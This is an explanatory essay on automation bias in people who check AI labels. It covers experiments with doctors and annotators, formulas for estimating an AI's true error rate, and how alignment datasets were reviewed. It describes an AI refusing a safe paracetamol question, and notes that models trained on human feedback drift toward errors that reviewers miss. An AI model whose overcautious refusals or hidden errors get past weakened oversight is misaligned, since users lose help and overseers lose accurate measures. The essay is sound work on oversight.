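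All ten readers worked without the AI first, so by the second round they may have become less inclined to call any case suspicious. That would explain part of both changes. Still, the results resemble those of the flight task, where omission errors were harder to reduce than commission errors. Experienced data reviewers may also be better at dismissing false alarms than at finding faults in unmarked items.

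### Policy experts with GPT-4's labels

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied expert judgement on material with no answer key. They asked four international policy experts to analyse hour-long interviews with people who influence AI policy in India.

In the first stage, the experts read their assigned transcripts and listed the topics they found. Two of them also received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, with its labels for each paragraph. The two who worked unaided found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into a list of 27. The two with suggestions found 14 and 12, which they merged into a list of 12. They mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics instead of adding their own. Differences between the transcripts may explain some of the gap in the number of topics.

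All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these were missing from GPT-4's list in any form, and the unaided pair had considered all five important. One of them, civil society advocacy, covered 16% of the first-stage material. Another, policing and surveillance, covered only 6%, but the experts insisted on keeping it. If everyone had started from GPT-4's list, perhaps nobody would have proposed it.

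The second stage was closer to a data audit. Each expert labelled one new transcript unaided and corrected GPT-4's labels on another, so every transcript had an unaided and an assisted set of labels, made by different people. The table gives each set's agreement with GPT-4's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Transcript | Unaided expert | Expert who saw GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | .37 | .84 |
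| Second | .50 | .62 |
| Third | .29 | .71 |
| Fourth | .60 | .69 |
| Average | .44 | .72 |

Suggestions also raised the experts' average speed from 96 to 225 words a minute, excluding one expert who was interrupted. The faster speed is close to adults' usual silent reading speed, which leaves little time to consider which of 20 definitions fits each paragraph.

Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the rise in agreement, but they calculated it as if the 176 paragraphs were independent. There were only four transcripts, and all four would move towards GPT-4 by chance one time in 16. The size of the shift is more persuasive than the p-value, especially since it resembles the shift among online workers who labelled the New York conversations. As in that study, the model also appeared more accurate when measured against the assisted labels. Assisted experts confirmed 71%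 of GPT-4's labels, compared with 44% for unaided experts.

Nobody established which labels were better, so some of the shift may reflect good suggestions. The experts objected to some of GPT-4's wording, such as "Gender Studies" for passages they thought were about gender issues. But those who thought aloud while working with its suggestions questioned its broad labels at first, then became more comfortable with them. They may have learned that the labels were sound, or they may have lowered their standards. All four already liked using language models, which could also matter, since people with favourable views of AI caught fewer errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

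### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments can show more directly whether experts resist errors, because the researchers know the correct answers. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

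| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and the most experienced group for an average of more than 15 years, according to Inside Precision Medicine. The two groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate when it was wrong. Testing reviewers only on correctly labelled items would therefore show little benefit from hiring specialists.

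Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings for comparison, so some radiologists might have misjudged the 12 images anyway. A smaller experiment by Pesapane and colleagues (2026), described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, did include unaided readings. The researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's advice came first, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of the altered cases, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Having radiologists make their own reading first helped only slightly. The most experienced then switched from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 28.3% of cases. Each group had only two radiologists, so the gap between groups is uncertain.

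Less experienced doctors may also gain more from an AI that is right. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane cites a 2026 study in which AI support raised general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

Knowing about AI does not make doctors immune to its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

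Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed recommendations also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. Since their recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the average. Some physicians did not see the bad advice because they did not consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* puts the share who did at about 70%.

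The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that the training was useless. It also had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point gap may come from the absence of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. A physician who rejected a flawed recommendation would still have lacked the correct one that the other group received.

Expertise seems to help most when a suggestion contradicts something the expert can see or already knows, as when an experienced radiologist recognises that a rating is wrong. It offers less protection against an AI's omissions, which led even veteran screening readers to miss cancers. It may also do little when several answers are defensible, as they were for the policy experts.

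### Who is an expert on how an AI should behave?

A radiologist's skill can be measured because a biopsy or a later scan eventually shows whether a reading was right. A reviewer who approves the refusal in the paracetamol example gets no such result. They could make the same mistake for years without finding out, so experience may not make them better at reviewing.

Judging the example also takes several kinds of knowledge. A pharmacist knows how alcohol affects the risk, a crisis counsellor knows how people who intend to harm themselves tend to ask, and the people who wrote the principle know what they meant by it. The pharmacist might be especially easy to persuade, because the rationale's medical claims, which a pharmacist is qualified to check, are true, but weighing the two risks takes a different skill.

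Radiology trainees in one simulation sometimes judged an image correctly but still deferred to the AI on how to manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that when the AI's estimate was wrong, trainees who had identified the correct BI-RADS category still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A reviewer could similarly recognise that the paracetamol question comes from someone trying to stay safe, and still approve the refusal.

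Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional moral philosophers, who might seem the natural experts on the remaining question of values. They found that the order of hypothetical moral cases influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, repeated the test with the trolley problem, which asks whether someone may sacrifice one person to save several. Making philosophers pause and consider different versions of the case did not reduce the effect.

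These experiments did not involve advice from an AI, and philosophers might resist an AI's argument better than they resist the effect of question order. But the results suggest that moral expertise does not guarantee stable initial judgments. In an audit, seeing several alarming examples in a row could change how a reviewer interprets the written principle, even if they never see the model's labels.

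A developer could instead define expertise by how well reviewers perform. It could ask the people responsible for a principle to discuss some difficult items without seeing the AI's view, then test which reviewers reach the same conclusions, including when they are shown a wrong suggestion from the AI. This would identify people who apply the developer's principle reliably. But even if they resist the AI's suggestions well, they may be the wrong people to ask if the audit is supposed to reflect what the public wants from an AI.

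## When is agreeing with the AI sensible, and what does it cost an audit?

When an AI is right more often than the person checking it, that person can usually produce better labels by agreeing with it. In the experiments described so far, every wrong suggestion that a reviewer accepts counts as a failure, but a sensible reviewer who can't tell which suggestions are wrong will accept some of them. However, if reviewers always agree with the AI, an auditor can't use their labels to find out how often it is wrong.

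### The case for following a better adviser

*Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) argues that researchers sometimes mistake good inference for a bias. Its main example is a pair of experiments in which Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. They told workers that an AI was 85% accurate and picked practice questions on which it was that accurate. On the main task in the second experiment, the AI was right only about 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who had no AI, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence of harmful anchoring.

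Collins points out that workers had good reason to follow the AI if they believed the experimenters. To match the unaided group on the questions the AI got wrong, they would have had to ignore it completely and lose its help on the questions it got right. In the experiment, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On this view the AI's answer is a prior, a starting belief based on evidence, unlike the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, which gave no information about the right answer.

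The same reasoning could mislead an auditor. If a developer tells reviewers that a model is 95% accurate, and they reasonably defer to the model, the audit will report high accuracy even if the developer's figure is wrong.

Collins also thinks that people follow AI too little more often than too much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found this in a fact-checking experiment with 1,501 people. Each person saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for instance, about 70% of statements marked 70% were true. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate copying it. Their main mistake was to overrate their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

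They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o gave it a 100% chance of being true than when GPT-4o gave it a 50% chance. People can therefore put less work into checking an AI and still overrule it too often.

Deferring to the AI is not always sensible. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, practised workers were more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, and seeing its full output made them less accurate.

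### A reviewer who is right 70% of the time

Suppose an AI labels 100 items "answer" or "refuse" and gets 90 right. A reviewer working alone would get 70 right and would be no more likely to make a mistake on the items the AI got wrong than on the others.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 63 | 27 |
| **AI wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The reviewer and the AI disagree on 34 items, and the AI is right on 27 of them (79%). A reviewer who knows this and has no other clue about who is right should side with the AI every time, which raises the reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 90%.

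Suppose the developer treats the reviewer's final labels as gold labels and counts each change as an AI error. The number of errors counted then depends on how often the reviewer keeps the AI's label despite disagreeing with it. The table assumes this happens on a random selection of the disagreements.

| Disagreements in which the reviewer follows the AI | Final labels that are right | AI error rate the audit reports |
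|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 34% |
| Half | 80% | 17% |
| 24 of 34 | 84% | 10% |
| All | 90% | 0% |

The true error rate is 10% throughout. The audit reports it correctly only when the reviewer happens to follow the AI in 24 of the 34 disagreements, and even then the AI would have been right on about eight of the ten items marked as its errors. If the reviewer always defers to the AI, the labels are the best in the table, but the audit reports an error rate of zero.

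### Following the AI at the wrong times

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI, which is the first column of the table above. The paper distinguishes reliance loss, which is accuracy lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, which is accuracy lost by following it on the wrong items.

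A reviewer who could recognise the seven items on which only the AI was wrong would follow it in the other 27 disagreements and get 97 labels right. A reviewer who followed it in 27 disagreements chosen at random would get about 86 right. Both rely on the AI equally often, so the whole 11-point gap is discrimination loss. Even the perfectly discerning reviewer would report an AI error rate of 7% instead of 10%, because they would miss the three items that both they and the AI got wrong.

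Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and found that people had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this did little harm. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, and they needed help to see which answers were doubtful.

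This analysis works only if researchers know what each person would have answered without the AI. Nobody records that in an ordinary visible audit, so a developer can't tell whether a reviewer reached the same answer independently or deferred to the AI.

### Why a sensible reviewer may stop looking

The reviewer in the example still reads every item before deferring, but someone who expects to defer has little reason to read them. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study a reviewer who can submit the AI's answer unchanged or make an effort to find its mistakes, while the employer sees only whether the final answer is right. They prove that if pay depends on accuracy alone, the pay needed to keep the reviewer checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

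Suppose checking a label takes effort that a reviewer values at five cents, and always finds an error if there is one. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a bonus for each correct label has to exceed 50 cents to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to exceed $5. Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another also gives them little reason to check, since they agree perfectly if they all submit the AI's answer.

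AI advice can reduce checking without making decisions worse. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a perfectly rational person who gets AI advice and then decides how much further evidence to pay for. They prove that when a question has only two possible answers, the advice never makes the person's decisions worse on average, however much checking it discourages.

When there are three possible truths, advice can leave the person it is meant to help worse off. In one example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be at low risk, severely ill, or suffering from a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor would run tests. The advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip them, even though the tests would have helped the patient more than the advice did. The theorem depends on the number of possible truths, and the doctor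 has only two options. A refuse-or-answer label is therefore not automatically safe, since a person asking about paracetamol might be careful, in danger, or looking after someone else.

### Getting the error rate back from a blind review

If the reviewer works without seeing the AI's labels, the developer can work out the AI's error rate from the disagreements. Call the AI's error rate e and the reviewer's h. With two possible labels, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If their errors are independent, the rate of disagreement is

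D = e(1 − h) + h(1 − e) = e + h − 2eh

and rearranging gives

e = (D − h) / (1 − 2h)

In the example this is (0.34 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 10%. The reviewer is a much worse labeller than the AI, and the AI is right in most of the disagreements, so the developer should not replace the AI's labels with the reviewer's. But the blind labels still measure the AI's accuracy correctly.

Medical researchers have long worried about the same problem. *Diagnostic accuracy* studies compare a new test with a trusted reference, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that whoever reads the reference should not know the new test's result. If that result helps decide the final diagnosis, the study will overestimate the new test's accuracy.

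According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), dataset auditors typically take a random sample and mark each existing label as correct or incorrect, so they see the label before forming their own judgment. For one dataset, a check of 300 items estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but researchers who later checked every item found 23.9%. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Anchoring is one possible explanation, but the later team may also have applied stricter rules.

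The formula is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction, which also allows a checker to be better at spotting wrong labels than at leaving right ones alone. If the checker rejects a share t of the wrong labels and a share f of the right ones, then

e = (D − f) / (t − f)

*SALUS* (2026) describes an automated tool for finding errors in benchmarks that have AI systems turn questions into database queries. The researchers labelled 200 random tasks from each benchmark by hand to measure t and f, then corrected the tool's raw counts. They estimated that about 37% of the tasks in one widely used benchmark had annotation errors, even after its maintainers had revised it.

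This kind of correction requires the developer to know the reviewer's own error rate, h. In the example, each point of error in h moves the answer by about two points, so setting h at 29% instead of 30% gives an AI error rate of 12%. The correction also requires a larger audit. For a standard error of two points, an infallible reviewer would need to make 225 checks, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would need about 580, and one who is right 70% of the time would need about 3,500.

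### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The most fragile assumption is that the errors are independent. Without it, the rate of disagreement is

D = e + h − 2s

where s is the share of items that both get wrong. Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Is Not Superseded*, use this identity to show how shared errors hide a model's true error rate.

Suppose s is 5% instead of the 3% in the example, because the items the AI gets wrong are somewhat harder for the reviewer too. The AI is still wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer 30%, but they now disagree on only 30% of items. The blind-review formula then estimates the AI's error rate as (0.30 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0, so two more shared mistakes per hundred items hide all ten of the AI's errors.

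Human and AI errors can overlap much more in practice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Groups of three people working without AI help were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The groups and Sonnet were both wrong on the same 22% of items, compared with the 13% that independent errors would produce. If we treat each item as simply right or wrong, putting these figures into the formula gives Sonnet an error rate of minus 37%.

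An impossible answer at least warns the developer that something is wrong. A plausible figure that is too low, such as 4%, would not.

Human reviewers and AI probably share some errors, partly because some items are hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), on errors by clinicians and language models, gives the example of breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists and for AI. Training may add to the overlap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that models trained on human feedback will tend to make the kinds of mistakes that people fail to notice, and a later human review is likely to miss these too.

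Even so, people may be a more independent check than another model. In Shi and colleagues' data, human and model errors correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

Chen and Le suggest that a model's error rate can look too low when other models write the gold labels. They tested ways for an AI assistant to decide when a stored fact about its user was out of date. One method sent doubtful cases to Claude Sonnet 5. It wrongly deleted 6.5% of the facts whose change was only hinted at, according to gold labels decided by a majority of three language models. The rate was 26.8% on new items, where a person labelled every case in which any of the three models had seen grounds for deletion. Chen and Le attribute part of the gap to errors that the model-written labels shared with the method, and the rest to choosing the best-looking method on a small sample.

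The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle shared errors if the developer measures t and f separately. In the example with 5% shared errors, the reviewer rejects 50% of the AI's wrong labels and about 28% of its right ones, and the correction again gives 10%. But measuring t requires a representative set of the AI's real errors, and a set compiled by similar reviewers would leave out the errors they miss.

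*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that a single correction for annotators' errors may fail when their error rates vary from one kind of item to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that an AI judge's error rates on one model's answers hold for another's. The same probably applies to human reviewers, so a developer would have to measure their error rates again for each new model.

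Showing reviewers the AI's view makes them share more of its errors. Shi and colleagues also gave people three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, groups that saw the candidates were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for groups that didn't. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to groups at random, so some of this difference may have another cause.

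Reviewers may not realise how much their view overlaps with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, and so count the same evidence twice. In the model, this can make their decisions worse even when the advice is informative. In the example with independent errors, a label on which the reviewer and the AI agree is right about 95% of the time. If the reviewer had only noticed the same cues as the AI, their agreement would add nothing to the AI's 90% accuracy.

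### Why a panel can do worse than one person

Developers often use a majority vote to make up for unreliable reviewers. This works if each reviewer is more likely than not to catch a wrong label, but if each is more likely to miss it, the vote misses more wrong labels than a single reviewer would. The table assumes that reviewers decide independently and are equally likely to catch every error.

| Chance that one reviewer catches a wrong label | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
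|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

At 40%, a majority of reviewers will usually approve the wrong label. Adding reviewers makes this more likely, so a larger panel would catch a smaller share of errors while making the audit look more thorough.

Seeing the AI's output can leave reviewers catching fewer than half of its errors. In Jain and colleagues' study, workers caught 61.5% of the AI's errors without seeing its reasoning and judgement, but only about 45% when they saw both. If each reviewer caught errors at those rates, panels of five deciding by majority vote would catch about 71% and 41%. Real sentences vary in difficulty, so actual panels would not match these figures, but voting would still tend to widen the gap between reviewers who see the AI's output and those who don't.

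A majority vote ignores lone objections, so a developer could instead send an item for further review if any of the five reviewers objects. If each reviewer catches 40% of the wrong labels, at least one would object to 92% of them. If each also objected to 10% of the right labels, the panel would send back 41% of those too. That much extra review could be acceptable for a small dataset or for dangerous subjects.

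Even reviewers who never see the AI's answer are not fully independent of one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, reports that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, compared with an average of 0.77 among three language models. Averaging five estimates whose errors all have a correlation of 0.2 is about as accurate as averaging 2.8 independent ones, and adding more such estimates never does better than five independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, five estimates are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The mathematics is slightly different for yes-or-no votes, but extra reviewers similarly add little if they all rely on one model.

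### The price of hiding the AI's view

Blind review lowered predicted accuracy only slightly in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Their best policy used GPT-4o's answers when its confidence was high and gave people the remaining statements along with its estimates, for a predicted accuracy of 75.1%. Hiding the individual estimates from people lowered this to 74.8%, and a second experiment found no statistically significant difference between the two policies. The estimates added little because GPT-4o's confidence was low on the statements people reviewed.

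That policy produces good labels but would make a poor audit, because nobody checks the statements the AI is confidently wrong about. People also have less to add as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. A developer could reasonably stop using people to label such statements, but would still need some people to check a random sample blind to know whether the model remained that accurate.

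### What "more accurate" means for a value judgement

This arithmetic assumes that each item has a right label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "right" in human labelling: the annotators' consensus and each annotator's own considered interpretation. If the label is meant to record an annotator's own interpretation, someone who disagrees with everyone else is not necessarily wrong.

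Suppose 100 people consider the paracetamol question without seeing the AI's label, and 60 want the model to answer while 40 want it to refuse. An AI that predicts majority opinion would label the question "answer". Judged by agreement with the majority, the AI is more accurate than any of the 40, but they have no reason to change their votes if the developer wants to know what people think. If they deferred to the AI anyway, the developer would record unanimous support for answering and wouldn't learn that 40 people had objected.

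Reviewers have a better case for deferring to the AI when the developer asks whether a label follows a written principle. The people who wrote the principle may have meant something definite by it, and an AI could be better than an ordinary reviewer at working out what they meant. A reviewer who knew that the AI had matched the writers' own decisions 90% of the time would have a good reason to follow it.

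The right answer may also depend on what the person talking to the model prefers. One of Shi and colleagues' datasets contains pairs of replies from emotional conversations, and the correct choice is the reply the original participant preferred. On the 412 test items, groups of three strangers picked that reply 46.1% of the time, and a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, picked it 41.0%. The strangers did not see all of the earlier conversation, which may have made the task harder. There is little reason to treat either the strangers or the model as the better judge of what the participant wanted.

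Before calling the AI more accurate, a developer therefore has to decide whose judgement counts and test the AI against it. The evidence for a factual label can come from a reference book or a laboratory, but the evidence for a value judgement has to come from people. If those people saw the AI's labels first, the 90% figure used to justify deferring to the AI may result from their having already deferred to it.

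## How is alignment data checked in practice, and what would an anchored check pass on?

In several well-documented projects, the people who produced the "human" labels could see an AI's opinion or easily get one. A few projects hid the AI's label, and Anthropic has described testing the trained model when no person had labelled the data. Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels suggest that mistakes on close calls do the most damage to the next model, and that the usual accuracy test would reveal little of that damage.

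### GPT-4 as adviser and inspector

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of 265,000 questions and answers for making models safer. Models built on Meta's Llama wrote the answers, and language models wrote about 78% of the questions. Twenty-eight full-time annotators then decided whether each exchange was safe. If it was not, they recorded which of 19 kinds of harm it involved and how severe the harm was.

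The team knew from earlier work that people label such material inconsistently even after extensive training, so they had GPT-4 assess each exchange first. Annotators saw its recommended labels and detailed analysis, and combined these with their own reading of the answer.

GPT-4 also did the first check of the finished work, covering 20% of the labels, and a batch went back for relabelling if fewer than 80% passed. A human quality team then sampled 10% of the batches that GPT-4 had accepted, and researchers sampled another 5% to 10%.

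Using GPT-4 as both adviser and inspector could discourage annotators from disagreeing with it. Suppose they reject its recommendations, with good reason, on a quarter of a batch. If GPT-4 gives the same answers when it inspects the batch, only about 75% of the labels pass and the whole batch goes back to the annotators. They might soon learn that accepting the recommendations saves work. The human inspectors can't easily correct this, because they see only batches that GPT-4 has already passed.

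The annotators don't seem to have copied GPT-4 wholesale. Ji and colleagues compared judgements from GPT-4 and four groups of people. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed least, at 82.3%, compared with a high of 88.2% between project managers and researchers. It is unclear whether the people in this comparison had seen GPT-4's recommendations. Ji and colleagues also say the joint process made labels more consistent, but anchoring would do that too, and they report no labels from people who had not seen GPT-4's advice.

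A model can influence a dataset without showing annotators anything, if it helps decide whose labels are kept. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on what AI agents should keep private, annotators explained their choices, and a language model checked every explanation against the person's labels and the scenario. The researchers then manually reviewed the annotators with low-quality explanations and removed some of them. This should catch careless annotators, but it could also lead to the removal of careful ones if the model misinterprets their reasons, although the manual review offers some protection.

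### Human labels made with a chatbot's help

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs, each a conversation with a better and a worse answer. They collected pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of the collected pairs contained text written by language models. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the authors, labelled a small part of the data, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair.

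Annotators saw a language model's notes on the pair of answers they were judging. The notes covered the type of task, whether it had an objective answer and how controversial it was. They also listed what users would want from a good answer and gave a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators could consult search engines and leading chatbots too. To save time on objective pairs, the team had a language model mark each answer correct or incorrect in advance, in batches.

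The rules left the final decision to annotators and banned them from relying entirely on a chatbot. Liu and colleagues write that they "still consider this process 'human annotation.'" They don't report how often annotators overruled a model's verdict, or whether annotators formed a view before reading it.

The help seems to have improved the labels. In one experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of assistance. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set and scored the models on outside benchmarks.

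| What annotators could use | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The AI's notes as well | 72.1 |
| Search engines, chatbots and other tools as well | 74.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled them. The gain from the AI's notes is about that large, so it could reflect those differences. The gain from the full set of tools is too large to explain that way. But those tools included web searches and running code, which supply new evidence as well as opinions, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a chatbot's verdict helped. About three quarters of the pairs had objective answers, and the benefit may be smaller for questions about values.

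A second comparison is less convincing. Liu and colleagues relabelled their gold set in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels. People without AI tools matched 81% of the objective labels and 76% of the subjective ones, while the full combination of people, language models and similar gold examples matched 93% and 84%. But annotators had been free to use AI tools when they made the gold labels, which may have favoured methods that used AI.

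Annotators also reviewed the AI's notes on 500 items, looking at the model's classifications and answering yes or no to whether each was right. They approved 96% of the task categories, but only 87% of the classifications of pairs as objective or subjective. The second classification mattered because it helped decide which pairs a model would mark in advance. The paracetamol question could easily pass as objective, since safe doses are a matter of fact. A model might then mark the refusal "correct" before anyone had considered whether refusing was wise.

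### Showing the AI's judgement only to dissenters

An influential early study had people vote first and showed them the AI's view only if they disagreed with it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for people when comparing chatbots. Six models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and chose the better one.

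When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's written judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. The person could call it wrong, call it reasonable but keep their choice, or call it reasonable and ask to change. People found the judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's judgements may therefore help people make better ones.

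That may be true, but the procedure could only move votes towards GPT-4. Suppose 80 of 100 votes match GPT-4's and 20 don't. If a third of the 20 switch, agreement rises to about 87. Nobody asks the people who cast the other 80 to reconsider, although some of them will have been unsure. If they had also read a good argument for the other answer and one in ten had switched, agreement would have ended at about 79. The 34% figure therefore doesn't separate the quality of GPT-4's judgements from people's willingness to change their minds when they read an argument.

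The appendix on data collection describes the three buttons but does not say whether the revised choices counted in the published results. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of votes, while people agreed with one another in 81%. If the 85% included revised votes, and 34% of dissenters had switched, the original agreement a would satisfy

a + 0.34(1 − a) = 0.85

which gives about 77%. Revisions would have raised agreement between people as well, so this doesn't settle whether GPT-4 would still have come out ahead.

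If only the original votes counted, the step didn't directly affect the headline result, but it may have affected it indirectly. Each person judged at least 20 questions. Anyone who disagreed with GPT-4 early on had read its reasoning before voting on later questions, so their later votes were not fully blind.

### Hiding the label, or testing the trained model

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for testing AI applications, shows reviewers an AI judge's labels and highlighted claims. To reduce automation bias, it has them pick a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". Their labels then become the trusted reference for deciding which AI judges are good enough to use. Having to choose may make reviewers think a little harder, but it seems unlikely to be enough to prevent anchoring. The students in Berzak and colleagues' grammar experiment also had to mark their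 approval explicitly, and the parsers' output still influenced them. Anchored labels would also make the test easier to pass for an AI judge that resembles the one that made the suggestions.

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) reports a blind audit of its AI labels. The method pairs an answer that failed one request with a different request that it does satisfy, so the worse answer becomes the better one. Three annotators judged each of 200 such items, reading the new request and two answers in random order without seeing the AI's label. The majority agreed with the label on 99% of items. Because the audit was blind, this agreement is real evidence that the labels were right. However, deciding which answer fits a request is easier than deciding whether a model should refuse, so other blind audits may find more disagreement.

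People's preferences do not always match synthetic labels so closely. *PADMÉ* (2026), which generates preference pairs for testing AI evaluators, compared its labels with a human majority on 150 pairs. The labels matched the majority on 73.3% of pairs before automatic filtering and on 84.6% of the pairs left after it. One filter seems to have done little to separate good labels from bad, because people agreed with the label on eight of the ten pairs it rejected.

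Some alignment data has no human labels for an audit to compare against. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company trained Claude to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude wrote the messages and answers, then ranked the answers, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. People chose the traits, and researchers closely checked how each one changed the model's behaviour. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a public version of this approach, in which people also write the principles by hand and models generate the training data.

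Checking the trained model avoids one source of anchoring, because the researcher doesn't read a rationale for each label. But researchers find only the faults they think to test for, and someone who knows that a model was just trained to be open-minded may read open-mindedness into its answers. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations researchers read or whether they knew which version of the model they were judging.

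But testing the model can reveal problems that no check of individual labels would find. Before they developed the ethical-advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 conversations in which an AI assistant had a chance to misbehave, and used an AI judge to keep only those in which it behaved well. Training on these lowered the model's misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The best version of the dataset, in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons, lowered the rate to about 3%. A reviewer asked whether the assistant did the right thing would have approved nearly everything in both versions.

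Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering the conversations with Anthropic's preference model, which worked even worse than the AI judge. They think this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations. A human reviewer could have corrected this shared weakness, but only by relying on their own view of good behaviour.

### Would people notice that a label was not theirs?

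Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if their choice was swapped for the answer they had rejected. Fifty online workers each chose the better answer in 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of these choices, a second page showed the chosen answer and asked for reasons. In four of these ten cases, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

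People pointed out the swap in 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people never did. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which traced the name to the planet Venus. The second page showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

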